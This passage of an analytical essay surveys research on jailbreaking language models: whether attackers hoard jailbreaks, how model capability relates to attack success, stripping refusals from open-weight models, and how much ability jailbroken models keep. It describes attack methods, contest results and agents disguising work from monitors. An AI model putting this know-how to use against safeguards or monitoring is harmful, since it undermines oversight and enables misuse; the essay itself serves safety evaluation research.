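The model also assumes that using a jailbreak destroys it, or nearly so. It compares one use now with one use later, and an attacker who could do both would have little reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, had already separated the two possibilities for states that hold secret means of breaking into an enemy's computers. Persistence, P, is the chance that such a resource still works next year if its owner leaves it alone. Stealth, S, is the chance that it still works if the owner uses it. The stakes vary from year to year, and the owner acts only when they reach some threshold. The value of the resource is then

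V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

where q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w discounts the future. In one of their examples, the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, P is 0.8 and w is 0.9. If S is 0.1, the owner does best to wait for stakes of 3 or more. If S is 0.8, so that use does no harm to the resource, the owner should use it every time. Saving pays when a resource keeps well and using it gives it away.

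With the same 12-month half-life, saving a jailbreak for month 13 is better for the attacker than using it in both months only if using it now would cut the chance of it still working in month 13 by more than about half. A vigilant developer could have that effect. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. But the essay notes that very common jailbreaks work on some new models, and attackers can use jailbreaks early and repeatedly against a developer that doesn't fix known weaknesses. Axelrod and Iliev offer a comparable explanation for why Chinese industrial espionage continued even though victims often discovered it: many of them had not kept their systems up to date.

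The assumption that attackers think strategically is the hardest to check. Axelrod and Iliev expected criminals who live off stolen credit card details to use what they have immediately, because their stakes are about the same every year. That argument is weaker when AI models keep improving, because the stakes then rise over time for criminals too. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), a study of a criminal market for exploits, found long gaps between successive exploits for the same software. The fastest quarter of new exploits appeared within about two months and the slowest quarter after more than a year. The study suggests that a new exploit often brings few additional victims, which would explain the gaps without hoarding.

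People of limited skill seem unlikely to wait strategically. To simulate how jailbreaks spread, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) assumes that novices use any jailbreak that works and are most likely to find popular ones. This is a sensible assumption, though not a finding. A person who copied a prompt from a website has no secret to protect, and someone else's use may stop the prompt from working at any time. The case for waiting applies to skilled people who find their own jailbreaks and to organisations that can afford to pay them.

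### Low misuse as evidence of safety

If some capable attackers are waiting, a low count of successful misuse could mean either that safeguards work or that the best attacks haven't started. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* found that models' replies to jailbreak attempts became less toxic over time, and interprets this as a sign of improving safety. It also infers natural limits on how sophisticated jailbreaks can get. The conversations it analyzed would not include jailbreaks that attackers are saving for later. The replies may well have become safer, but the inference about natural limits is much weaker if the best jailbreaks are the most likely to be missing.

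An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a record could leave out. Suppose ten attackers each have a jailbreak that would cause one unit of damage today and has a half-life of a year. Eight use theirs now, and two wait 13 months. The record now shows eight units. The two who wait can expect to add 3.8 units later, almost half of the amount already recorded, although they are only a fifth of the attackers.

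In computer security, stolen passwords and publicly known flaws account for most of the intrusions in many companies' data, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that this does not show that zero-days matter little in real attacks. Zero-days are expensive to find and difficult to use, so attackers use them sparingly, and some of those attacks never come to light. The paper also warns against assuming that a valuable market in zero-days means cheaper discovery will transform every attacker's finances. Similarly, a reason to hoard jailbreaks is not evidence that anyone hoards them.

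How strongly low misuse suggests that safeguards work depends on h. If even secret jailbreaks last less than about three months, nobody gains by saving them, and low misuse is better evidence. If they last a year or more, it is weak evidence. A developer could measure h by having its red team keep some successful jailbreaks out of the company's training data and retry them on each new version. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin criticise Axelrod and Iliev's model for relying on quantities that are difficult to measure. The essay's half-life has the same weakness without such a test.

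Developers could also shorten h by offering bounties for jailbreaks. Axelrod and Iliev argue that when more people search for exploits, someone is more likely to rediscover any given one, so its owner has reason to use it sooner. Bounties should likewise make hoarding jailbreaks less attractive. They would also make the record of misuse a better guide, though some attacks would happen earlier.

If the owner of a saved jailbreak sold or published it after a much stronger model had come out, people of limited skill could still gain a better way in and a better model at once. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of safeguards, in which a universal jailbreak appears and novices start to use it. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold, because the novices' projects were slow. That would leave time to fix the safeguards or restrict access,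 which the developer allows itself a month to do. They don't claim the same for harms that an attacker could cause in a few days, which they leave as an open problem.

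## Are more capable models harder to jailbreak?

Clymer and colleagues' simulation begins when someone finds a universal jailbreak. Other researchers have measured how hard it is to find one, and whether it gets harder as models improve. Their results seem to disagree. Panfilov and colleagues used AI models as attackers and found that the success rate drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, drew on attacks by people and found that a model's capability is a poor predictor of how well it resists them.

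### AI models as attackers

Panfilov and colleagues used 22 open-weight models to attack 29 target models, testing more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They first removed the attackers' safeguards, because a safety-trained model usually refuses to help jailbreak another one. The targets ranged from a Llama model with one billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, and included closed models from Google and Anthropic.

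In each pair, the attacker worked on the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, using up to four methods that imitate human red-teamers. It had up to 25 tries at each request, and a request counted as broken if a separate judge model found any of the answers harmful. The researchers then kept the result of the best method. Their success rates therefore describe a persistent attacker using its most effective method, and a single attempt would succeed much less often.

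They measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. The highest success rate that any attacker reached against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly above that. A curve fitted to these rates accounts for 83% of the variation between targets (R² = 0.83), excluding four early Llama models that resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted.

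The curve has the shape of an S. An attacker far ahead of its target breaks nearly every request and gains little from being further ahead, while an attacker far behind breaks almost none. In between, a small change in the capability gap makes a large difference. The formula is

logit(s) = k × [logit(a) − logit(t)] + b

where s is the success rate, a and t are the exam scores of attacker and target, and logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The logit stretches the scale near its ends, so a rise in score from 0.89 to 0.99 counts as more than four times as large as a rise from 0.20 to 0.30. The median line across targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. On that line, an attacker that exactly matches its target breaks about 31% of requests.

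To forecast how people will do against future models, the researchers treat a human red-teamer as an attacker who scores 0.898. The table gives the formula's results for that attacker and for one who scores 0.60.

| Target's exam score | Success rate of an attacker scoring 0.898 | Success rate of an attacker scoring 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 91% | 31% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 8% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 2% |
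| 0.95 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Panfilov and colleagues assumed the human score, since they tested no people. Elsewhere in the paper they give 0.89 as an example of a human expert's score, which few people could reach in physics, law and psychology at once. A person of limited skill would be closer to the right-hand column, where the attacker already fails almost every time against a model that scores 0.90.

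But an exam probably doesn't measure a person's talent for jailbreaking. Among the AI attackers, success tracked scores in the social sciences more closely than scores in science and engineering, and the researchers suspect that persuasiveness is the reason. Nearly all abilities rise together in AI models, so almost any exam can gauge them. People's abilities vary more independently, and a gifted con artist may know no physics. The paper cites a 2025 study by Kritz and colleagues in which the best AI attackers did about as well as experienced human red-teamers, which partly supports using AI attackers as stand-ins for human ones. But the paper acknowledges that people keep learning and carry an exploit from one harmful task to the next, which its four attack methods don't capture.

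The forecast also goes beyond what the researchers tested. For each target, they varied the attacker and found that weaker attackers succeeded less often. The target's safeguards stayed the same, so the effect of the attacker's ability is clear. The forecast is about a fixed attacker facing increasingly capable targets, whose safeguards also differ. The targets that scored well above 0.62 were closed models from large companies, which probably also put the most work into safety, so part of the steep fall in attack success may come from that work. The researchers would have liked to measure safety effort directly, for example by the computing power used for safety training, but developers rarely disclose it. However, a curve they fitted only to open Qwen models closely matched the results against closed models from Google and OpenAI, which supports their forecast.

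Changes to the set-up shifted the curve without changing its shape. A stronger attack method made jailbreaks possible across a wider gap. Every attacker did better on ClearHarm, a collection of unambiguously harmful requests about catastrophic risks, than on HarmBench. This is slight evidence against the idea that capable models resist because they understand the user's intent, which should be easier to see in these requests.

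### Experts against commercial safeguards

UK AISI measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In tests of biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, that time rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, a roughly 40-fold increase. An attack that was already public worked on the earlier system, but the team had to develop a new one for the later system.

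The increase is probably more than 40-fold for someone of limited skill. Anyone who found the public attack could have used it on the earlier system, but UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did to devise an attack like the one that broke the later system. The experts may also have improved during those six months, in which case a red-teamer whose skill had stayed the same would have needed more than 7 hours.

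Two systems can't establish a trend, and Davies, whose team did this work, considers time a fairly rough measure. He also reports that, on a single model, his team needed about 5 hours to get answers about biological misuse and about 10 minutes to get answers in other harmful categories. The model was equally capable in both cases, so capability alone can't explain the thirtyfold difference. Davies attributes it to companies' dedicated work on a small set of dangerous requests. UK AISI adds that developers can more easily block a category with few legitimate uses, because they lose less by refusing. Times also varied widely between companies, from about 30 minutes for one recent model to about 5 hours for another.

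Safeguards in biology, the best-defended field, therefore do little to stop someone who wants help with something else. An expert could still get past safeguards in other fields in minutes. By the time of its report, UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

Davies recalls that when he entered the field, people thought smarter models might understand situations too well to be talked into giving harmful answers. He has not seen evidence that this is the main source of improvement. UK AISI notes that a more capable model can even be easier to attack if its developer doesn't improve the defences to match, for instance when the monitoring system understands less than the model.

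### The public competitions

The statistic behind these remarks comes from a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as one where the agent was a medical clerk with access to patients' records. The models were anonymous, so participants could not target a company they thought was weak. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 29, and every model broke its rules repeatedly.

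The organisers then chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most models broke their rules in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 tries. UK AISI compared success rates with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability as measured by GPQA accounted for about a tenth of the differences in robustness.

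*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives examples that help explain the low figure. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed considerably in how well they resisted attacks. GPT-4.5 was an order of magnitude larger than GPT-4o and did better on benchmarks, but was not correspondingly harder to break. The paper reports a negative correlation between capability and vulnerability that is too large to dismiss, but the pattern is inconsistent from model to model. Extra reasoning time slightly improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's resistance and did almost nothing for o3-mini's.

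*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models. Attackers' success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between a model's GPQA score and the success rate against it was −0.31 (an R² of about 0.1), almost exactly the same as in the earlier contest.

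That correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.3), but with only 13 models, this is weak evidence against a trend. The 95% confidence interval around the measured correlation of −0.31 runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so we can't rule out that capability helps models resist attacks considerably. The contest does show that something else matters a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, both score around 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and how its developer trained it matter more than raw capability.

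In the follow-up, successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. An attacker needs about 200 tries for one success at a 0.5% success rate, and about 12 at 8.5%. Success also varied by setting, and participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 settings despite 12,000 attempts. A few skilled people had an outsized influence on the results, so the average success rate doesn't show how often a typical participant succeeded.

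An unskilled person who gets hold of a skilled attacker's attack on the best-defended model can often use it on other models too. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks on every model, the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5, the best-defended, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus.

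### Do the results conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict between the two sets of results comes from the different ranges of models they cover. The AI-attacker experiment targeted very weak models as well as strong ones, while both competitions used only models that were near the frontier or at least large. A relationship that is clear across the whole range of capability can be hard to see in a narrow part of it, just as height predicts success at basketball better in the general population than among professionals.

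The tasks differ too. HarmBench tests whether a model will give a harmful answer. The competitions mostly tested whether an agent would break the rules of its job, and the follow-up used only prompt injections, in which the model has to work out whose instructions to follow. Being good at judging a user's intentions may help less there. The human attackers could also try as often as they liked and borrow what had worked on other models, whereas Panfilov and colleagues stopped their attackers after 25 tries.

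The competitions show that models with the same capability score often aren't equally hard to break, which conflicts with a curve that depends on the capability gap alone. Panfilov and colleagues' own data include four early Llama models, which they excluded, that were exceptionally hard to break for their ability. They attribute this to how Meta trained them. Later Llama models returned to the general pattern. Heavy safety training can evidently outweigh capability, but a developer can stop doing it.

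Comparing models that differ in size but have the same safety training would isolate the effect of capability. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues came close to this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using small open models whose training they controlled. These were ten Pythia models, with roughly 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and several sizes of Qwen2.5. The researchers trained most of them to classify texts, for example as spam or legitimate email, and then used automated attacks to make the models misclassify them. Without safety training, larger models were only sometimes harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model 50 times larger than another was easier to fool, and on a task that involved comparing word lengths, size made no difference.

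Unlike models without safety training, Qwen2.5 chat models, which their developer had trained to refuse harmful requests, were steadily harder to jailbreak at larger sizes. Howe and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks. Larger models learned more from each example and were often better at resisting kinds of attack they hadn't been trained on, although each round of training took more computing power. On this evidence, size makes safety training more effective but is a poor substitute for it.

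When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker's success rate rose at every model size in the study. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders might gain the advantage once models are large enough. That extrapolates far beyond the models they tested, which had at most 14 billion parameters. The attacks were also strings of text optimised by software, a method that people of limited skill don't usually use.

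Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the paper, discussed an early version of this work in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk at a FAR.AI event (Gleave, 2024). He concluded that bigger models are harder to exploit "but they're also more valuable to exploit", so the balance between attack and defence stays about the same. In terms of the earlier formula, p falls and v rises by similar amounts. This was a judgement, since he had no measurement of v, but the measurements of p made it a reasonable one. On the spam task, a thousandfold increase in model size had cut the attack's success rate from about 90% to about 10%. Gleave also thought that jailbreaks that socially manipulate a model might become more effective as models grow more capable, because the models pick up more misleading patterns from their training data. If so, the methods that people use would hold up better than the automated ones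 in his experiments, which is the opposite of what Panfilov and colleagues expect.

Comparisons between models from the same company give some support to both sides. In the follow-up contest, larger Claude models were harder to break, with attack success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Of the rerun attacks, 16% succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out after the contest, and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison slightly favors the newer model, since some of the attacks were written for Gemini 2.5 Pro and none for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are counterexamples. Fable 5.1 gave about twice as many harmful answers as Fable 5 in the automated campaign described earlier. More capable successors are usually but not always harder to break, and nobody outside the companies can say how much of the improvement came from extra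 safety work.

### The record of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is the best candidate for an exception to the pattern that testers jailbreak every model they test. Anthropic reported thousands of hours of red-teaming on it, and as of 30 June 2026 nobody had reported a universal jailbreak.

If testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and were equally likely to succeed in any hour, we could conclude with 95% confidence that finding one takes at least about 1,000 hours on average. That is six months of full-time work for one person, which would deter nearly everyone of limited skill, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could afford it. Real testers also differ in skill and follow each other's leads, so some hours are more likely to succeed than others. And anyone who found a universal jailbreak and meant to use it would have had no reason to report it.

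There is also little evidence on whether Fable 5 itself is harder to fool. Much of its protection comes from Anthropic's classifiers, which don't make the model any smarter and could presumably have given a weaker model much of the same protection. FAR.AI cheaply jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both were recent flagship models.

Anthropic concedes that narrow jailbreaks still work. An attacker who needs only one kind of help may therefore succeed even though testers found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours.

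### Open-weight models

All these measurements concern attackers who have to get past a model's safeguards by prompting it, which users of open-weight models don't have to do. They can switch off any monitoring system that came with the model, and UK AISI reports that basic techniques cheaply remove its trained refusals. The developer can't fix a weakness after release, because it no longer controls the copies. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

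Panfilov and colleagues removed the safeguards from all 22 of their attacker models with a short round of extra training. Scores on MMLU-Pro changed by at most four percentage points, although some models became noticeably worse at following instructions. Larger models lost their refusals more easily than small ones. The study also tested some of the same models as targets with their safeguards in place, and the more capable ones were generally harder to jailbreak. A real attacker would have no reason to jailbreak an open-weight model whose safeguards can be trained away, so the difficulty shown by the S-shaped curve is avoidable for these models.

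Removing safeguards takes some technical knowledge, but one person can do it and share the result. Developers have few defences against this. UK AISI mentions early evidence that leaving certain harmful material out of training data can stop a model from learning dangerous skills while keeping useful ones, but says it is unclear how precise or effective this would be in practice.

Open-weight models also weaken the forecast for closed ones. If a person has an unguarded open model carry out the attack, success depends on that model's ability instead of her own. The relevant gap is then between the best open models and the closed model she wants to break. UK AISI cites outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind in 2025. If that lag stays about the same, the capability gap may too, and the curve then predicts a roughly constant success rate even as both kinds of model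 become far more capable than the person using them. Panfilov and colleagues similarly advise developers to retest their deployed systems whenever somebody releases a much stronger open model.

### Testing the same people on successive models

None of these studies followed the same people from one model to the next while holding safeguards constant. A study that did so would need to include complete beginners and give everyone the same harmful requests and the same number of hours. UK AISI is well placed to arrange this, because developers already give it access to some models with different safeguards from those on the public version. To keep safeguards constant, a developer could switch off its classifiers or use the same ones with every model.

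The study would have to randomize the order of the models for each person, because people learn as they go and the later models would otherwise look easier than they are. It would also help to let only half the panel use jailbreaks that others had published. If only the half working alone did progressively worse against newer models, the capability gap would be real but would protect nobody once a single expert had shared a method. The study would have to report results for beginners and experts separately, since a few skilled people did so much of the damage in the competitions.

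The closest thing to this at present is the Gray Swan contest, which Dziemian and colleagues intend to repeat every quarter with new settings and the latest models. If the organisers kept a couple of old models in each round and tracked returning participants, they could estimate how much of any change in success rates came from the models and how much from the people. If success rates fell as capability rose while safeguards stayed the same, that would be the first direct evidence for the forecast about human attackers. If success rates stayed level, the gains since 2024 would be due to developers' spending on safeguards, and a company that stopped spending could lose those gains with its next model.

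## Does a jailbroken model keep its abilities?

A jailbreak may make a model worse at the attacker's task. The model might misread the request, make elementary mistakes or invent details. The success rates in the previous section mostly don't reflect this, because judges assess whether an answer is harmful, and a wrong answer can look harmful to a judge who can't check it. In the formula N × p × v, success rates measure p, while the ability a model keeps after a jailbreak is part of v.

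*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) compared automated scores for jailbreaks with human judgement. Inventors of jailbreaks often claimed success rates near 100%, but human judges rated the results much less effective than the usual automated scoring did. The paper suggests this is because jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable. *AgentHarm* (2024), a set of malicious tasks for AI agents, suggests that jailbroken models keep most of their ability. On the tasks it didn't refuse, a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, against 82% on similar harmless tasks. GPT-4o scored 84.2% against 89.9%. But those figures come from a single jailbreak, and a language model did some of the marking.

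### The jailbreak tax

Dangerous answers are hard to mark. Judging a set of bomb instructions takes an expert, and outside researchers rarely have an unguarded version of the model to compare it with. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both difficulties by making models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers like an exam. They define the jailbreak tax as

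J = (B − A) / B

where B is the model's normal accuracy, before anyone taught it to refuse, and A is its accuracy when jailbroken. For example, the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters normally solves 93.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems. Under the costliest attack in one test it solved only about 8.5%, so J = (93.9 − 8.5) / 93.9, or 91%.

A counts only the questions that the model answered, so the tax doesn't measure how often a jailbreak gets past refusals. A jailbreak that rarely works can still have a low tax.

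Nikolić and colleagues used three methods to make models refuse. They instructed Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters to refuse all biology or maths questions. They also trained the two smaller models to refuse, which is closer to how developers build in refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded maths problems to seem to be about bombs or drug trafficking. To check that the strange subject matter wasn't confusing the model, they also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, and used its accuracy on those as the baseline.

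"The Jailbreak Tax" tested eight kinds of attack. The worst reduced accuracy on maths by 92%, while others barely reduced it. Overriding the instruction to refuse restored the model's full accuracy, and retraining the model to answer restored nearly all of it. The model had therefore kept its abilities while refusing, and the attacks themselves caused the loss.

An attack's success rate was a poor guide to how much accuracy the model lost. Some attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, yet attacks on this model reduced its accuracy by as much as 26%. Harder questions did not increase the loss either. On the hardest competition maths problems, the attack with the largest effect removed more than 80% of the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy, but it removed even more on the grade-school problems.

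Model size made no clear difference either. Most attacks reduced the abilities of the 405-billion-parameter model about as much as those of the two smaller models. That is evidence against the idea that jailbroken models keep more of their ability as models improve, but the comparison is limited. The three models belong to the same generation, and only the two smaller ones had been trained to refuse, so the largest was tested under the least realistic form of refusal.

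### Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6

Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their 28 jailbreaks. They tested five Claude models, including Opus 4.6, which they also ran at maximum thinking effort. The five benchmarks cover graduate-level science, general biology, virology, laboratory protocols and DNA cloning plans. They asked every question in ten ways and kept the best result for each combination of model, jailbreak and benchmark. They did the same for each model without a jailbreak to get a fair baseline.

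The table shows their published scores averaged over the five benchmarks. The last column is the average of the five relative losses, so it differs slightly from the relative loss calculated from the two averages.

| Claude model | Score without a jailbreak | Average score when jailbroken | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
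| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

Models lose less performance to jailbreaking at each step up in capability. The stronger models lost no more than the weaker ones on nearly all of the 28 jailbreaks, so a few unusual jailbreaks don't account for the trend. At maximum thinking, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its score under the strongest known attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

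A jailbreak typically lowered a model's performance to the normal level of a model one or two steps weaker. At maximum thinking, jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks and scored within a few points of unjailbroken Opus 4.5 on four of them. An attacker who jailbreaks the newest model may therefore get close to the full abilities of the previous one.

Losses were larger on questions that require reasoning. A benchmark's need for reasoning was measured as the gap between a model's score when it answered at once and its best score when it could think first. This gap was about 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a graduate science test, and about one point on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. Averaged over all models and jailbreaks, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. The amount of text a jailbreak added to the question also predicted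 the loss well (rank correlation 0.69), but how unusual the text was made no significant difference. Jailbreaks seem to use up some of the model's effort, leaving less for hard questions.

The relative drop in a multiple-choice score can understate how much ability a jailbroken model loses, because a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. On WMDP Bio, Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%, or 47% counting only the part of each score above 25%. The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking from 2.3% to 3.2%. Weak models therefore probably lose more ability than the table shows, which would mean the loss shrinks more steeply as models grow more capable.

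The study also covers only one developer's models, and the researchers work for that developer. The result is unflattering to their employer's newest products, so a bias in its favour seems unlikely, but outsiders would have to repeat the work on other companies' models to know whether the trend holds for them. Zhu and colleagues expect that it does, and ask for such replications. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so the averages describe how much ability a model would keep if somebody got through with a similar method. The questions were harmless stand-ins for harmful ones, and the researchers assume that the losses carry over. Even after a jailbreak, a model might answer a dangerous question less fully than a harmless one, and this design couldn't detect that.

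### Why the two studies disagree

The models in the two studies overlap little in ability. The strongest Llama model that Nikolić and colleagues tested normally scores 82.8% on WMDP Bio, roughly level with the 82.2% of Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model that Zhu and colleagues tested. That is only one exam, and the two teams asked the questions differently. But both findings could be right if jailbreaks greatly reduce the abilities of models up to about that level and reduce those of stronger models less. Consistent with this, Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its score when jailbroken.

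The two studies also used different attacks. Several of those that reduced ability most in Nikolić and colleagues' tests used another AI model to reword the request. If the rewording garbles the question, a more capable model still can't recover the missing information. Most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used keep the question intact but make the model do extra work before it can answer. More capable models can do that work more easily, and those that think for longer have more room for it. The loss of ability from these jailbreaks should therefore shrink as models improve, but the loss from garbled questions may not. This explanation is incomplete, because in some of their tests Nikolić and colleagues told the rewording model not to change the question itself.

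Trying ten prompts and keeping the best score also favoured the stronger models. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 most often did best when asked only for the answer, whereas the Opus models made good use of longer instructions. With one fixed prompt, scores under most jailbreaks would have been several points lower, and the stronger models would probably have lost more points. Zhu and colleagues used the best of ten because a serious attacker would tune their prompts in the same way. But an attacker of limited skill may not, and has no answer key for harmful questions. They could practise on harmless questions first, if they thought of it. For such an attacker, the jailbreak tax is probably higher than the table shows.

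Finally, the studies measured slightly different things. In the first, the jailbreaks had to stop the Llama models from refusing, and the largest model still had an instruction to refuse in its context while it answered. Zhu and colleagues applied their jailbreaks to questions that the models had no need to refuse. Conflicting instructions could have caused some of the loss of ability in the first study but none in the second.

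The Claude study is the better guide to current models because it tested several generations of much newer models, but the earlier study gives better evidence on how much the tax depends on the choice of attack.

### Long tasks

Much of the harm that worries people would require long tasks rather than answers to exam questions. A small loss of ability may matter more on long tasks, because errors can build up. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must go right, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. It completes the task 37% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the figure for each step to 98%, the model completes the task 13% of the time, so a loss of about 1% on each step cuts the completion rate by 64%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, which makes the effect weaker.

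Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% in a preliminary agent test, which is consistent with this. They gave open-ended biology research tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training, which used tools and delegated work to other AI agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. The loss ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% across the nine jailbreaks they tried, whereas the same model lost 8% to 15% on the exam questions.

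Each score rests on only 30 tasks, so the 40% could be too high or too low. The researchers also had to adapt jailbreaks written for single questions. Where a jailbreak depended on disguising the work, the agents kept up the disguise in only 27.5% to 76.5% of their turns, depending on the method, so a real monitoring system would have caught them. If they had kept it up throughout, their performance might have fallen even further. On the other hand, a skilled attacker might design a method that suits agents better. The attack that barely lowered performance on exam questions did much worse here, which the researchers attribute to a poor fit with the task rather than a loss of ability.

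OpenAI published a contrasting result in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of the card by the security vendor Penligent, reports that OpenAI tested the strongest jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks that can involve hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks when jailbroken and 83.6% when not, a relative drop of 0.7%. UK AISI's testers also found universal jailbreaks for the model before its release, and Penligent reports that these too appeared to preserve its performance on public security benchmarks.

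The jailbreak tax is therefore not always high on long tasks. OpenAI's jailbreak was the best result of an enormous search, while Zhu and colleagues modified existing chat jailbreaks. The tax may also differ between biology research and computer security. The two results suggest that the tax on agent work depends heavily on how much effort goes into the attack. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, OpenAI's search would cost an outsider $700,000, far more than a person of limited skill and means could afford. UK AISI's testers often needed only hours, but they are experts and had inside information about the safeguards. An unskilled attacker could expect a low tax only if somebody with more resources published or sold a jailbreak of this quality.

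The tax also doesn't measure whether the jailbreak gets past the safeguards. With blocking switched on, OpenAI's attack succeeded 10.0% of the time. That rate fell to zero after OpenAI added protections against that particular attack. A jailbreak that preserves nearly all of a model's ability can therefore be of little use to an attacker if the developer knows about it.

### The ability that remains

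Whether the tax shrinks matters less to an attacker than how much ability is left after it. From the definition of J, that is

A = B × (1 − J)

A model's normal ability, B, rises from one generation to the next, so the ability an attacker gets, A, rises too unless the jailbreak tax, J, grows fast enough to cancel the gain. If B doubles and J starts at 20%, J would have to reach 60% to keep A the same. Neither study found an increase close to that.

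Even the Llama results imply that larger models are more useful when jailbroken. The smallest model normally scores 82.1% on the grade-school problems and the largest 95.1%, so an attack that halves both scores leaves them with 41% and 48%. In the Claude results, the average jailbroken score rose from 41% for Haiku 4.5 to 76.5% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. If jailbreaks had still removed a third of the normal score, Opus 4.6 would have reached about 56%. More than half of the increase therefore came from jailbreaks removing a smaller share of the normal score.

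On the DNA cloning benchmark, jailbroken Opus 4.6 lost 17% of its normal score at its ordinary setting and 25% at maximum thinking. The larger loss did not make the model safer, because maximum thinking also raised the normal score from 75.8% to 97.0%. The jailbroken score therefore rose from 62.7% to 73.2%.

A shrinking jailbreak tax can't keep raising damage indefinitely, because the tax can't fall below zero. Cutting it from 33.1% to 7.7% increases the share of ability that an attacker keeps by 38%, but removing the remaining 7.7% would add only another 8%. On exam questions, then, attackers have little more to gain from a lower tax on the strongest Claude model. They could gain more on long biology tasks, where removing a 40% tax would increase the share of ability they keep by two thirds.

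Using the earlier calculation of damage over a year, we can roughly convert these taxes into delays. If a jailbreak's value doubles each time capability does, which is every 4.3 months, a 40% tax delays the attacker by about three months, and the 92% loss that Nikolić and colleagues found delays him by about 16 months. If each doubling of capability adds only one unit of value, the delays are about three months and a little over four years. These figures rest on the crude assumption that losing a share of exam questions or tasks reduces the harm by the same share. A half-right plan for an attack may be worthless, and an attacker may need only one success in many attempts. The figures also assume that the attacker can use whatever the model provides, no matter how little he knows.

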